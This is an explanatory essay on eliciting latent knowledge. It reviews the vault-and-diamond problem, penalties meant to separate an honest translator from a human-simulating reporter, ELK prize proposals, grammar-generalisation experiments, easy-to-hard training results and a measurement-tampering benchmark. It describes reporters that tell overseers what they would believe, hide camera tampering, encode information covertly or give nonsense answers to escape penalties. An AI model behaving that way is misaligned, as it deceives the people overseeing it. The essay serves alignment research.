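When both reporters fit every label, a penalty might still separate them. A penalty is an extra term in the loss that depends on a reporter's internal workings, and training should prefer the reporter with the smaller penalty. Christiano and colleagues rejected a penalty if they could describe one plausible predictor for which it would favour the human simulator. They wanted a method that works in the worst case, so we can't infer much from their counterexamples about how often a penalty would fail in practice.

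A complexity penalty is the obvious candidate for favoring the translator over the human simulator. The simulator needs a whole model of how people reason about the world, while the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human concepts. If the reporter has to answer just one question, the dictionary needs only a few entries, but the simulator still needs most of the human model.

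However, the length of the dictionary depends on the predictor. People think about solid objects, but a predictor might work with molecules, atoms or fields. Each extra layer makes the entry for "diamond" longer, while the human model stays the same. Christiano and colleagues give an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in large blocks, and explain these counts with a few kinds of object that move or flicker in regular ways.

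The translator must store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object. At one bit per cell, five patterns of 10 by 10 cells take 500 bits, and five of 100 by 100 take 50,000. The rules humans use to describe how the objects behave grow more slowly with pattern size. If the human simulator takes about 5,000 bits in both cases, a complexity penalty selects the translator for the small patterns and the simulator for the large ones.

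A penalty on computation time has a better chance of favoring the translator. The simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even a simple question, whereas the translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the translator may have to examine very many of them, while the computation needed for human-style reasoning stays fixed as long as the training questions are easy to reason about. The trainer would need questions that take a lot of computation to answer from the video but little to look up in the predictor. If the questions are extremely hard, such as asking for the content of an encrypted message, both reporters might fail to answer them. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a suitable set of questions exists, and they found this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones.

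Another penalty targets reporters that rely on variables the predictor computes late. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which is computed last, while the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond. But this penalty can still favor a reporter that gives wrong answers. Suppose a thief first disables the camera so that no trace of a theft could ever appear, and will steal the diamond only if this succeeds. Once the predictor has worked out the tampering, it is settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the thief will take it. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as either the diamond's safety or people's belief in it is certain will finish before the translator, and it will be wrong if the theft goes ahead.

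A translator also depends on the exact layout of its predictor. If it detects diamonds by comparing the 38th and 187th variables, it will produce nonsense with a predictor that stores something else there. The human simulator needs only the actions and the video, so it works with many predictors. The trainer could therefore penalise a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ predictors, and the simulator works with all of them but the translator with only 2⁴⁰⁰. The simulator's penalty is then 1,000 bits and the translator's is 400, so the translator can be up to 600 bits longer than the simulator and still be preferred.

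In this example, the penalty can give the translator an advantage of at most 1,000 bits, roughly the length of the predictor's description. But a predictor can have a short description even if it takes an enormous amount of computation to run, like the Game of Life, while its translator takes tens of thousands of bits to describe. Christiano and colleagues point out that a human simulator can also escape the penalty by first checking that it has the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers otherwise. This check is short if the predictor's description is short. They consider the question open because a realistic predictor must also describe the starting state of the world, including the people in it, which takes many bits.

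The last penalty is for inconsistency across inputs. Suppose a harmless-looking action, such as reading one memory location over and over, has a 49 per cent chance of corrupting the camera, and the vault has a separate 1 per cent chance of stopping the thief. The predictor gives the diamond about a 50 per cent chance of appearing safe. People don't know that the action can corrupt the camera, so they put the chance of tampering at 1 per cent too. When a simulated person sees the diamond, tampering and a stopped thief are equally good explanations, and the person has little reason to believe both.

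Over many predicted videos, the human simulator therefore reports tampering about a quarter of the time and a safe diamond about a quarter of the time. If the two reports were independent, it would give both for about 6 per cent of videos, but it does so for less than 1 per cent. The translator's reports show no such pattern, so a trainer could penalise it. But a more elaborate simulator could adjust its answers to pass every check people know how to make. The extra work depends mostly on the human model, so it might still be less work than translating a very large predictor. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight".

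### What looked most promising

Christiano and colleagues were most excited about trying to tell the two reporters apart by the reasons their answers are consistent, but they could only sketch this approach and had no good definition of a reason. For example, people expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven, and both reporters' answers may satisfy this expectation. The translator's answers might do so because the predictor has one unit for each of the two facts, with a strong connection between them. The simulator's answers do so because it searches for a story that people would find consistent.

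They also hoped to combine penalties on time and late variables with consistency checks. Even a bad reporter might then need to contain a direct translator, which the trainer could try to extract. They thought this was plausible but less than 50% likely.

A further idea extends Christiano's earlier 2021 post, *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. A reporter could contain a few facts about diamonds, for example that they are rare, hard and sparkly, instead of a full definition in terms of quarks. A search could then find the arrangement of quarks that fits those facts, and only the bits in the facts would count toward the reporter's complexity. The difficulty is stopping the search from finding the human simulator, which fits the same facts. Evan Hubinger explored the original proposal in a 2021 follow-up subtitled "lots of problems and some solutions".

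If a system had to be deployed without a full solution, Christiano and colleagues recommended training many reporters with different data and penalties, and rejecting an action if any of them reports tampering. This approach needs only one reporter to detect the tampering, but it would stop working if training rewarded reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with each other.

### Proposals from the ELK prize

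In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the vault problem, offered prizes for better solutions. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 across 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. A proposal won a prize if it survived every counterexample known at the time. The organisation then raised new objections to all the main families of proposals.

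The largest group of prizewinning proposals rewarded a reporter if a second AI could use its answers, for example to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. The translator's answers contain information about what really happened that the video leaves out. But a human simulator could pass the same test by encoding information in its choice of words. Even if the trainer controls the wording, the simulator could encode information in its answers to questions that the video leaves open, because people can't check those answers.

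Another winner, Sam Marks, proposed penalizing answers that change abruptly. For example, a thief might put up a faked picture in one second, then in half a second in the next theft, then in a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. At that point the human simulator's answer suddenly changes from "no" to "yes", while the translator's stays at "no". The objection is that the predictor might store its information in something like sentences. Inserting "not" would then barely change its internal state but greatly change the facts it represents, so the translator's answers would change abruptly too.

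The proposal closest to a simplicity prior trains a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and penalises only the change from one reporter to the next. Suppose the first predictor is simple enough that the translator is the shorter reporter. Each later update to the translator takes 50 bits, while switching to a human simulator would take 2,000. After a hundred updates, the translator has grown by 5,000 bits, but the penalty has never favoured a switch because each update was smaller than the switch would have been. Machine-learning researchers commonly have a similar hope that a system which is honest early in training will stay honest, because small updates are enough to keep it honest.

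The Alignment Research Center objects that a predictor can acquire an entirely new way of predicting the world, even if this has little influence at first. The translator then needs a new dictionary all at once. If that dictionary takes 3,000 bits to specify, a human simulator for the new part is simpler to specify. The result is a reporter that translates some of the predictor's knowledge and simulates people for the rest.

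Some entrants suggested training the reporter on a series of increasingly careful judges, hoping it would extrapolate to the truth. But it might extrapolate only to the answers of a judge somewhat better than the best one in training. That judge would still miss some kinds of tampering.

### When the facts are cheap to read off

None of these counterexamples shows that training usually favours the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues themselves thought the baseline might plausibly work because the predictor already has to understand a scene, and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer.

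In the best case, a single unit in the predictor tracks whether the diamond is in the room. Naming that unit among a million takes only 20 bits, whereas a human simulator built from scratch would need a full model of human reasoning. The translator would be far shorter, and the size of the predictor would hardly matter, since naming one unit among a trillion takes 40 bits.

This advantage disappears if the predictor also has a unit that tracks what an observer believes, because naming that unit also takes 20 bits. Christiano's earlier post mainly discussed a reporter that reuses the predictor's model of people in this way. Christiano and colleagues later focused on simulators built from scratch, because these are a threat even when the predictor contains no model of people.

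Whether the truth or an observer's belief takes fewer bits to read from a model probably depends on what the model learned to predict. A model that predicts vault videos constantly needs the position of the diamond, but needs an observer's beliefs only when they affect what the camera records. A language model learns to predict what people write, which depends on both what they believe and what is true, so it may represent both in an accessible form. Experiments with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, can test this. If both take about the same number of bits to read, a simplicity prior gives little indication of which one the reporter will use.

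### The cost of labelling errors

When two rules are nearly the same length, a few mistakes in the labels can determine which one training selects. Christiano and colleagues note that simulating people is "in some sense the correct way to produce labels", because people produced the labels.

Suppose that 100,000 yes-or-no labels include 500 errors, a rate of 0.5 per cent, and that a model of the labeller predicts all of them. Encoding the labels with an honest rule that gives its own answers a probability of 0.995 takes 0.0072 bits for each correct label and 7.64 bits for each error. The total is about 4,540 bits, of which 720 are for the correct labels and 3,820 for the errors. The model of the labeller needs no extra bits for the labels, so its total description is shorter if the model is less than about 4,540 bits longer than the honest rule.

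| Predictable errors in 100,000 labels | Bits saved by reproducing them |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 28,640 |
| 500 | 4,540 |
| 50 | 620 |
| 5 | 79 |
| 1 | 18 |

A single error takes 18 bits to specify, almost as many as it takes to identify one unit in a million. With a million labels and an error rate of 0.5 per cent, the saving grows to 45,400 bits.

These figures assume that the model of the labeller predicts exactly which labels are wrong. Random slips add the same number of bits under both rules. Now suppose the errors are partly predictable, so that all 500 fall among 2,000 tricky questions, but nobody can predict which of the 2,000 the labeller will get wrong. A rule that is only 75 per cent confident on the tricky questions and certain elsewhere needs about 1,620 bits to encode the labels, a saving of 2,920. But the honest rule can make the same saving, while still favouring the correct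 answers, if it also recognises the tricky questions and lowers its confidence there. So errors favour a model of the labeller only to the extent that it can predict them better than a warning that a question is tricky.

Christiano and colleagues treat labelling errors as less fundamental than the choice between two reporters that fit perfect labels. If the honest reporter has an advantage with perfect labels, training can still favour it despite some errors. By the figures above, a 620-bit advantage would offset 50 predictable errors in 100,000 labels. Christiano and colleagues add that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had discussed the same problem earlier, put more weight on the errors and expected them to cause trouble for sufficiently powerful AI.

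Christiano and colleagues also suggest ways to reduce labelling errors. Training could penalise an answer only when people are confident that another is better, and an AI critic could point out possible mistakes so that people withhold doubtful labels. If a few labels determine which of the two reporters training selects, the trainer might find them by measuring which examples most affect the reporter's answers to confusing questions, then check or discard them. Collecting a billion labels without an error would require an error rate of about one in a billion, which they consider potentially achievable with enough care. That seems optimistic given how many errors survived expert vetting in FrontierMath, although its problems are research-level rather than easy.

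### Can simplicity separate knowledge from mistakes?

A trainer could also accept that the model will learn to imitate people, and try to remove the human mistakes afterwards. This requires separating what a person is aiming at from how they fall short. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that favouring short descriptions can't make this separation when inferring a person's preferences.

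They describe a person by a policy π, which gives the person's action in every situation. A reward function *R* represents what the person wants, and a planner *p* represents how the person turns wants into actions, with all the biases and lapses this involves. The pair (*p*, *R*) fits the person if *p*(*R*) = π. Many pairs fit. Take someone who smokes and keeps trying to stop:

| What the person wants | How the person acts on it |
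|---|---|
| To stop smoking | gives in to cravings |
| To do exactly what they do | chooses perfectly |
| Nothing | follows fixed habits |
| The opposite of everything they do | always makes the worst choice |

All four accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching the person for longer doesn't help. Nor does simplicity. Any pair that fits produces π when we apply the planner to the reward, so a description of the pair is also a description of π, apart from a fixed number of extra bits. In the other direction, we can turn a description of π into the account with perfect choices by adding a short perfect planner and a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. If *K* is the length of the shortest description, then for every pair that fits,

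$$K(\text{perfect planner},\, R_\pi) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c_1 \;\le\; K(p, R) + c_2,$$

where *R*<sub>π</sub> is that reward and the constants don't depend on the person. No account can be much shorter than the one in which the person never makes a mistake. The same reasoning works for the accounts with no wants or with opposite wants. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reasonable account is probably longer than these, because it contains extra information about which actions are mistakes. To choose it, we need assumptions about people that their behaviour alone doesn't supply.

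A similar construction works for labels. One account of the hurried person's answers is that the person aims for the true sum and sometimes loses track of a carry. Another is that the right answer is whatever the person writes, so they never make mistakes. The second account is at most a constant longer than the shortest description of their answers.

Questions of fact often have evidence besides the person's answers. In the vault, a predictor that wrongly represents the diamond as safe will predict badly when the faked picture later tears. The predictor can learn from such evidence where the diamond is, but the evidence doesn't determine whether the reporter reads off the diamond's position or works out what an observer would believe about it.

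## Which rule do language models adopt when the data allow two?

Shah and colleagues tested image networks on data that two known rules fit perfectly. Researchers can test language models in the same way if they know the answers to the hard questions and withhold those answers from the model. The usual test case comes from English grammar.

### Two ways to form a question

English turns many statements into yes-or-no questions by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "do" or "does", to the front. If a statement has two auxiliaries, a learner could move the one that belongs to the main verb or simply the one that comes first:

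| Statement | Move the main auxiliary | Move the first auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| The zebra does chuckle. | Does the zebra chuckle? | Does the zebra chuckle? |
| The zebra does see the yaks that do read. | Does the zebra see the yaks that do read? | Does the zebra see the yaks that do read? |
| Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle. | Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle? | Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle? |

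The two rules give different results for the last statement because a clause with its own auxiliary comes between the subject and the main verb. The main-verb rule is hierarchical because it depends on how phrases nest inside one another, while the first-verb rule is linear because it depends only on word order. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children must have an inborn bias towards the hierarchical rule, since they all learn it despite rarely hearing questions like the one in the last row.

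In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) gave neural networks a similar problem. The training questions came only from statements like the first two. The networks also practised copying statements, including ones like the third, so they saw hard sentences but never the questions made from them. A trainer who has hard problems but no trustworthy solutions to them is in a similar position.

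The test scores the first word of each hard question. A network that follows the hierarchical rule always gets this word right, and one that follows the linear rule always gets it wrong, though both can score 100 per cent on new easy sentences. Most of the networks garbled the rest of the hard questions, so the score measures which verb they put first and not their general ability in English.

These networks were recurrent, meaning they read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of each design and found that small technical choices changed which rule the networks adopted. A design called the GRU, when combined with one type of attention (a mechanism for looking back at earlier words), chose the main verb in 78 per cent of hard sentences in the median run. The LSTM, which engineers often treat as interchangeable with the GRU, did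 so in 5 per cent.

Unlike an LSTM, a GRU keeps its internal values between −1 and 1. When the researchers added a similar limit to the LSTM, its score rose to 43 per cent, and when they removed the limit from the GRU, its score fell to 54 per cent. A network without this limit can count more easily, and counting words may make the linear rule easier to learn.

The GRU did not favor hierarchical rules in general, though. In a second task, the networks changed "my zebra by the yaks swam" to the present tense. The correct verb is "swims", but a network that matches the verb to the nearest noun writes "swim". Every network that read word by word mostly followed the nearest noun. Only a network built around the correct grammatical tree of each sentence favored the hierarchical rule in both tasks. When McCoy and colleagues gave the word-by-word GRU examples that fit only one rule, it could learn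 either rule about equally well, so its choice on ambiguous data reflected a preference rather than an inability to learn the other rule.

### Longer training and a broader loss

Early results for transformers were similar. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported a strong preference for the linear rule. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), Murty, Sharma and colleagues found that this conclusion depended partly on when training stopped. They trained ten transformers at each of five depths for at least 300,000 steps. Accuracy on new easy sentences soon stopped improving, but accuracy on hard ones kept rising long afterwards. At the best depth, average accuracy on hard sentences reached about 80 per cent on tasks where earlier papers had reported less than 20.

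The earlier researchers had stopped training when the score on easy held-out examples levelled off. This is normally sensible, but here two snapshots of the same model could score equally well on those examples and follow different rules. Depth also mattered, as most runs at intermediate depths eventually got over 80 per cent of the hard sentences right, while the shallowest and deepest models rarely or never did.

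In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues identified the training loss as another cause. In the earlier experiments, the loss covered only the question the model had to write. Murty and colleagues instead trained language models, which predict every word, including those of the original statement. Ahuja and colleagues compared five kinds of loss on five tasks, including German questions and English passives. Only the loss that covered every word consistently led to the hierarchical rule.

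Models trained with this loss averaged 76 per cent on English questions over five runs. With the other four losses, the average never exceeded 60 per cent, even in models with up to 16 layers. These models also trained for a long time, so early stopping can't fully explain the older results.

Computing the loss on every word can favour one rule even when no example shows the answer to a hard question. The model can lower this loss by learning how sentences are built, which may make the hierarchical rule easier to use. In the addition example, by contrast, the loss covered only the answers, which were the same under every rule.

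A single model can also contain both rules. Ahuja and colleagues switched off some of a transformer's attention heads, the components that carry information between words, without changing any weights. Early in training, the complete model got 30 per cent of hard sentences right. With only one subset of heads active, it got 100 per cent right. With a different subset, it got none right but still got every easy sentence right. They could extract both rules this way for most of the training run. But they needed hard sentences with known answers to select the heads, so a trainer without them couldn't use this method to extract the intended rule.

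When the researchers supplemented the original 100,000 examples with 10,000 that fitted only the hierarchical rule, the complete model reached perfect accuracy on hard sentences within a few thousand steps. A search through 128 settings then found no subset of heads that followed the linear rule. The added examples made up a large share of the data, one in eleven, so this doesn't show that a handful would be enough.

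### When is the hierarchical grammar more probable?

A language model has to predict complete sentences, and Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a hierarchical grammar may be a simpler description of those, even though "move the first verb" looks like the simpler rule. They tested this on an easier task, in which the model only chooses the verb form in sentences such as "my zebra by the yaks swims".

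They wrote two grammars, each a set of rules for generating sentence patterns such as "determiner, singular noun, verb". The hierarchical grammar can define a noun phrase once and use it as both subject and object. The linear grammar builds sentences from left to right and needs separate rules for different positions. To generate 18 patterns, the hierarchical grammar needed 21 rules and the linear grammar needed 22. To generate 180 patterns, they needed 38 and 63.

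Ahuja and colleagues scored each grammar by its prior probability times its fit, which makes the same trade-off as a two-part code. The prior is lower for grammars with more symbols and rules. The fit is the probability that the grammar would generate the patterns in the data. They also included a grammar that memorises a list of patterns and one that lets any type of word follow any other. The table gives natural logarithms, so higher numbers (closer to zero) are better. It covers only the patterns that both main grammars generate, which made up the training data:

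| Grammar | Prior, 120 patterns | Fit, 120 patterns | Total, 120 patterns | Total, 12 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| Memorised list | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any order | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 patterns, the hierarchical grammar has the best total, and transformers trained on 50,000 sentences with these patterns chose the hierarchically correct verb in almost all the hard cases. With 12 patterns, the any-order grammar has the best total, and the transformers chose the hierarchically correct verb about half the time, showing no preference for either rule.

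This agreement between theory and experiment is based on two datasets, and the paper presents it only as a correlation. With 12 patterns, the hierarchical grammar still scores better than the linear one, so the theory matches the result only because a third grammar, the any-order grammar, scores better than both. The any-order grammar doesn't make verbs agree with anything, even in easy sentences.

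The ranking also depends on counting each pattern once, following earlier work on how children learn grammar. The 50,000 training sentences contain each of the 120 patterns about 417 times on average. The linear grammar fits one copy of the patterns better by 23, while the hierarchical grammar's prior is better by 252. If every sentence counted, the difference in fit would grow with each copy while the difference in priors stayed the same. The linear grammar would overtake the hierarchical one after 11 copies, and by 417 copies the memorised list would beat both. So of the four explanations, the hierarchical grammar best accounts for which patterns occur, but not for the full set of sentences the transformers learned from.

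### Same data, different seeds

The sentences that a model only has to copy can determine which rule it uses for questions. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept the training questions the same, changed only the copying examples, and trained 50 transformers on each version. No model learned the hierarchical rule without copying examples, or with copying examples in which clauses came only after the main verb. When every copying example had a clause between the subject and its verb, most models learned it.

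Qin and colleagues think this happens because such clauses vary in length, so a model can't predict the main verb well from the words just before it and has to keep track of the subject. In the tense task, too, raising the share of these sentences from 5 to 50 per cent led most models to learn the hierarchical rule, even though every training example still fitted both rules. A trainer could therefore influence which rule a model learns by changing the mix of easy examples, or by adding hard inputs without answers.

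Changing the mix doesn't guarantee which rule a model adopts, though. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 80 transformers on each of several mixtures of copying examples. All training questions fitted both rules. The 80 runs on each mixture differed only in their random seed, which sets random choices in training such as the initial weights.

When the share of copying examples with a clause before the main verb reached 10 per cent, average accuracy on hard questions jumped from near zero to about 80 per cent. But the individual runs fell into two groups, one with zero accuracy and the other with 80 to 100 per cent, and this split remained even when the share was 90 or 100 per cent. More of these sentences made the hierarchical rule more likely, but every mixture still produced some runs that learned the linear rule. Zhao and colleagues suggest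 that even their most favourable data may not have been varied enough.

The researchers also varied the depth of the model at the 90 per cent mixture. Most three-layer models scored around 70 per cent on hard questions, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent but some scored zero, so the deeper models followed a rule more consistently, though not always the intended one. The split between the two groups of six-layer models also appeared when the researchers measured loss instead of counting right and wrong answers, so all-or-nothing scoring alone does not explain it.

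Qin and colleagues tested their models every 2,000 steps and found that in some runs, accuracy on hard sentences rose and fell throughout training, while accuracy on easy ones stayed steady. In the question task, every run that settled ended with either zero or 100 per cent accuracy on hard sentences. For an unstable run, the rule that the final model follows may depend on when training stops.

Addition shows a similar split. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 transformers of each size on sums of up to 35 digits, written with hints that marked matching positions, and tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes, some runs nearly always succeeded and others nearly always failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. Someone who trained only one model of each size could easily have seen a sudden jump and concluded that only models above that size can learn to add longer numbers.

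A single run is therefore weak evidence about what a training recipe produces. If several independent runs all adopt the same rule, we can calculate how large a share of future runs might still adopt another:

| Runs that all adopted the same rule | Share that might adopt another, with 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | up to 95% |
| 5 | up to 45% |
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 80 | up to 3.7% |

Ahuja and colleagues used five runs for each setting, and so few can easily mislead. If three-quarters of all runs follow the hierarchical rule, all five will follow it about a quarter of the time. Averages can mislead too, since a score of 70 per cent could mean that every model is right on 70 per cent of hard questions, or that 70 per cent of models are always right and the rest always wrong.

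A trainer who can test the finished model on hard questions doesn't need to know what other seeds would have done. But if nobody can check the hard answers, the trainer might judge the model's safety by whether an earlier model, trained the same way on a task with known answers, learned the intended rule. One earlier seed that did so is only weak evidence that the new model is safe.

### Pretrained models

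All the models so far started from random weights. Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, instead fine-tuned four models that had already learned from large amounts of text. The table shows how often each chose the main auxiliary in hard English questions, next to a small transformer trained from scratch:

| Model | Main auxiliary moved |
|---|---|
| Small transformer, no pretraining | 7% |
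| T5 | 87% |
| mT5 (multilingual T5) | 99% |
| BART | 96% |
| mBART (multilingual BART) | 59% |

On English passives, the pretrained models chose the correct noun 80 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the small transformer. When the researchers randomised the pretrained models' weights before fine-tuning, the models relied mainly on word order. The preference for hierarchy therefore came from pretraining on text, not from the models' design.

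However, the pretraining text probably included some questions like the one about the dancing zebras. If so, only the fine-tuning data were ambiguous, and the models had already seen the answer to the hard cases. Mueller and colleagues used unlikely sentences about yaks and walruses so that the models couldn't simply repeat familiar phrases, but the models could still have learned the rule itself during pretraining. This helps a trainer who only wants the right rule, provided that the pretraining text includes hard cases that follow the intended rule.

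The amount and type of text also matter. According to Mueller and colleagues, a 2020 paper by Warstadt and co-authors found that models trained to fill in hidden words need large amounts of text to acquire many hierarchical generalisations. Ahuja and colleagues describe later work by Mueller and Linzen, in which models needed far less text to develop a hierarchical preference when trained on speech directed at children than when trained on Wikipedia.

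A model can also learn from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. Ahuja and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Mueller and co-authors that tested this with grammatical tasks. Results varied widely between models, and models trained on code generalised better. The training mix therefore seems to matter for prompting as well as for fine-tuning.

A preference that a model shows in fine-tuning may not carry over to prompting, though. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) used both methods to teach artificial languages to 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. When a model had only partly learned a language, it gave new strings similar probabilities under both methods, but the probabilities diverged as it got better. Results from prompting also changed when the researchers used different symbols for the same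 grammar. The experiment didn't set two known rules against each other, so it doesn't show which rule either method would favour.

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) compared language models with people who had to work out what a made-up word meant from labelled shapes. One meaning was "blue or small, but not both". The language models matched people's answers at least as well as the best earlier models, which search through combinations of logical operators such as "and" and "not". If this similarity extends to ambiguous examples, a pretrained model may often choose the rule that a person would guess. The comparison doesn't test this directly, because people in the original experiment saw the correct labels after every set of shapes and could discard wrong guesses.

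### Does the simpler rule win?

The claim that models adopt the simpler rule fits most of these results only if we choose how to measure simplicity after seeing which rule they adopted. The linear rule is simpler as an instruction about word order, and most networks trained from scratch to produce only the question adopted it. The hierarchical rule may be simpler as part of a description of complete sentences, and models that predicted every word often adopted it. The hierarchical rule may also require a smaller change to a pretrained model. To predict the rule from simplicity, we would need to know beforehand which of these measures applies. Ahuja and colleagues calculated simplicity separately from the training results, but their ranking reverses if repeated sentences are counted.

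The variation between seeds is harder to explain. A learner that always adopted the shortest consistent rule would adopt the same one every time. If training instead picks each rule with a probability proportional to its weight under a simplicity prior, as it roughly did in Valle Pérez and colleagues' small networks, and four runs in five follow the hierarchical rule, then that rule's advantage is only two bits. The hierarchical and linear grammars for 120 patterns differ by 229 in natural logarithms, or about 330 bits, and an advantage that large would practically never produce a linear run. The grammars describe a different task, so this isn't a contradiction, but it suggests that description lengths calculated from grammars are a poor guide to how often a network will learn each rule.

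Networks reliably learned the right rule from examples that ruled out the wrong one, but a trainer with only easy labels doesn't have such examples. Building a network around the correct grammatical tree of each sentence also worked in both of McCoy and colleagues' tasks, but the researchers had to supply the trees. Pretraining, a loss on every word, longer training and a different mix of sentences all made the hierarchical rule more likely without needing answers to hard questions. But the researchers needed those answers to find out that the changes helped. In another task, the same changes might favour the wrong rule, especially if one rule is to say what is true and the other is to say what people believe, since pretraining text contains plenty of both.

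## Do reliable easy labels teach a model to track the truth?

The grammar experiments could show which rule a model had learned because the two rules gave different answers on hard sentences. Benchmarks of hard questions can rarely show whether a model has learned to give the true answer or the answer a well-informed person would give. Somebody has to be able to write the answer key for each question, and a model that always predicts that person's answers correctly will match the key perfectly. If experts got 3 per cent of the key wrong, a model that predicted their answers would score 100 per cent, while a model that always gave the true answer would score 97.

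### High scores on harder questions

The best-known evidence that easy training data is enough comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, by Hase, Bansal and colleagues. They measured a model's accuracy on hard questions after it had seen easy examples, hard examples or none, and calculated

$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{none}}{\text{hard} - \text{none}}.$$

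If a model scores 50 per cent with no examples, 58 per cent with easy ones and 60 per cent with hard ones, the easy examples recover 80 per cent of the gain from hard ones.

Most of their results are for Llama-2-70b, a pretrained language model, on science questions, trivia and mathematical word problems. Easy data usually recovered 70 to 100 per cent of the gap, sometimes with only ten examples in the prompt. The benefit shrank when the examples were very easy. On college science questions, examples from the American eighth grade recovered 74 per cent of the gap, while third-grade examples recovered 57 per cent.

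Ten school questions can't teach a model much college science, so Hase and colleagues think the examples draw out knowledge the model already has, perhaps through an internal representation of truthfulness that works at every level of difficulty. But a representation of what an educated person would answer could produce the same scores. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only questions people had reliably labelled, and that some answers may have been in the model's pretraining data.

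Kordi and colleagues got less encouraging results. They sorted the questions in six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, using a formula from educational testing in which a model's chance of answering correctly depends only on its ability minus the question's difficulty. They then trained models on one level at a time. The gains were largest at neighbouring levels and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and some models scored lower than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many academic subjects, models trained on the easiest tenth did well on slightly harder questions, but their performance fell quickly in the harder half.

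Part of the disagreement comes from how the two teams defined difficulty, since questions that are hard for people are often not hard for models. The teams also measured improvement differently. If easy training and hard training each add one percentage point, that is a tiny gain by Kordi and colleagues' measure, but a full recovery of the gain from hard training by Hase and colleagues'. Kordi and colleagues also used models already trained to follow instructions, so easy examples may have had less ability left to bring out.

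Neither result shows which rule the models learned. A model could do very well on hard questions by answering as an expert would, or do badly despite having learned the intended rule because it lacks the necessary knowledge.

### A pull towards familiar text

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built tests to tell such rules apart in reward models, which compare two responses and judge which better follows an instruction. They assembled 69 distribution shifts, each with one dataset for training and another for testing.

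The paper's main measure, elicitation, is a model's accuracy on the test dataset divided by the accuracy it can reach when trained directly on that kind of data. For example, after training on programming instructions, LLaMA-30B got 84 per cent right on American history. The paper reports this as 87 per cent elicitation, so the model must have reached about 97 per cent when trained on history. After training on easy Raven puzzles, in which the solver completes a pattern of shapes, it scored 75 per cent on much harder ones, a figure the paper calls accuracy in one place and elicitation in another. Guessing between two responses gives 50 per cent accuracy.

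Other shifts tested for particular mistakes. One instruction asks for a lowercase answer naming an animal that barks, but mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often scored the disobedient answer higher in cases like this. They also scored common misconceptions above accurate answers, and scored accurate answers above inaccurate ones when the instruction asked for an inaccurate answer.

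Clymer and colleagues compared these choices with those of a rule that needs no fine-tuning: pick the response that the pretrained model predicts better. The fine-tuned model agreed with this rule on 70 per cent of the test examples and gave the right answer on 66 per cent, so the rule described its behaviour slightly better than "choose the response that follows the instruction" did.

Models' reliance on predictability correlated only weakly (0.2) with how accurate it was in training, though the relationship should be stronger if they had learned it as a shortcut from the training data. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning picks up features common in internet text, such as the persona of a helpful or agreeable person. They call their evidence for this explanation weak, but it would fit the idea that pretraining shortens the description of some rules. Larger models did better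 on changes of subject and difficulty, but on average they did no better on the tests for particular mistakes.

Clymer and colleagues then selected 15 varied shifts on which ordinary fine-tuning had done poorly, and compared several other methods on them. The best was Mass Mean Shift, which subtracts the model's average internal activity for bad responses from its average for good ones, and scores new responses along the resulting direction. Even this method did no better, or barely better, than chance on 6 of the 15. They chose these shifts partly for their difficulty, so this isn't a failure rate for shifts in general.

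They scored the methods by differential elicitation, which subtracts the predictability rule's accuracy and then divides by what the model can reach. Mass Mean Shift averaged 12 per cent and ordinary fine-tuning 4 per cent, when about 48 per cent was possible. Ordinary fine-tuning did better on data like the training data, with 94 per cent accuracy compared with 86 per cent for Mass Mean Shift. A trainer who chose between them by their scores on easy examples would therefore have chosen the method that did worse on the distribution shifts.

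A failure on these tests is more informative than a success. Clymer and colleagues note that a model could do well on all of their tasks by imitating people who judge well.

### A diamond made of Python

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns Christiano and colleagues' vault into short Python programs. A vault object holds a diamond, and a protector and a robber each run a few lines of code. Three checks at the end measure the vault's shine and hardness and test whether its printed description mentions a diamond. For instance, a robber can take the diamond and leave an equally hard rock, while other code forces the remaining two checks to pass.

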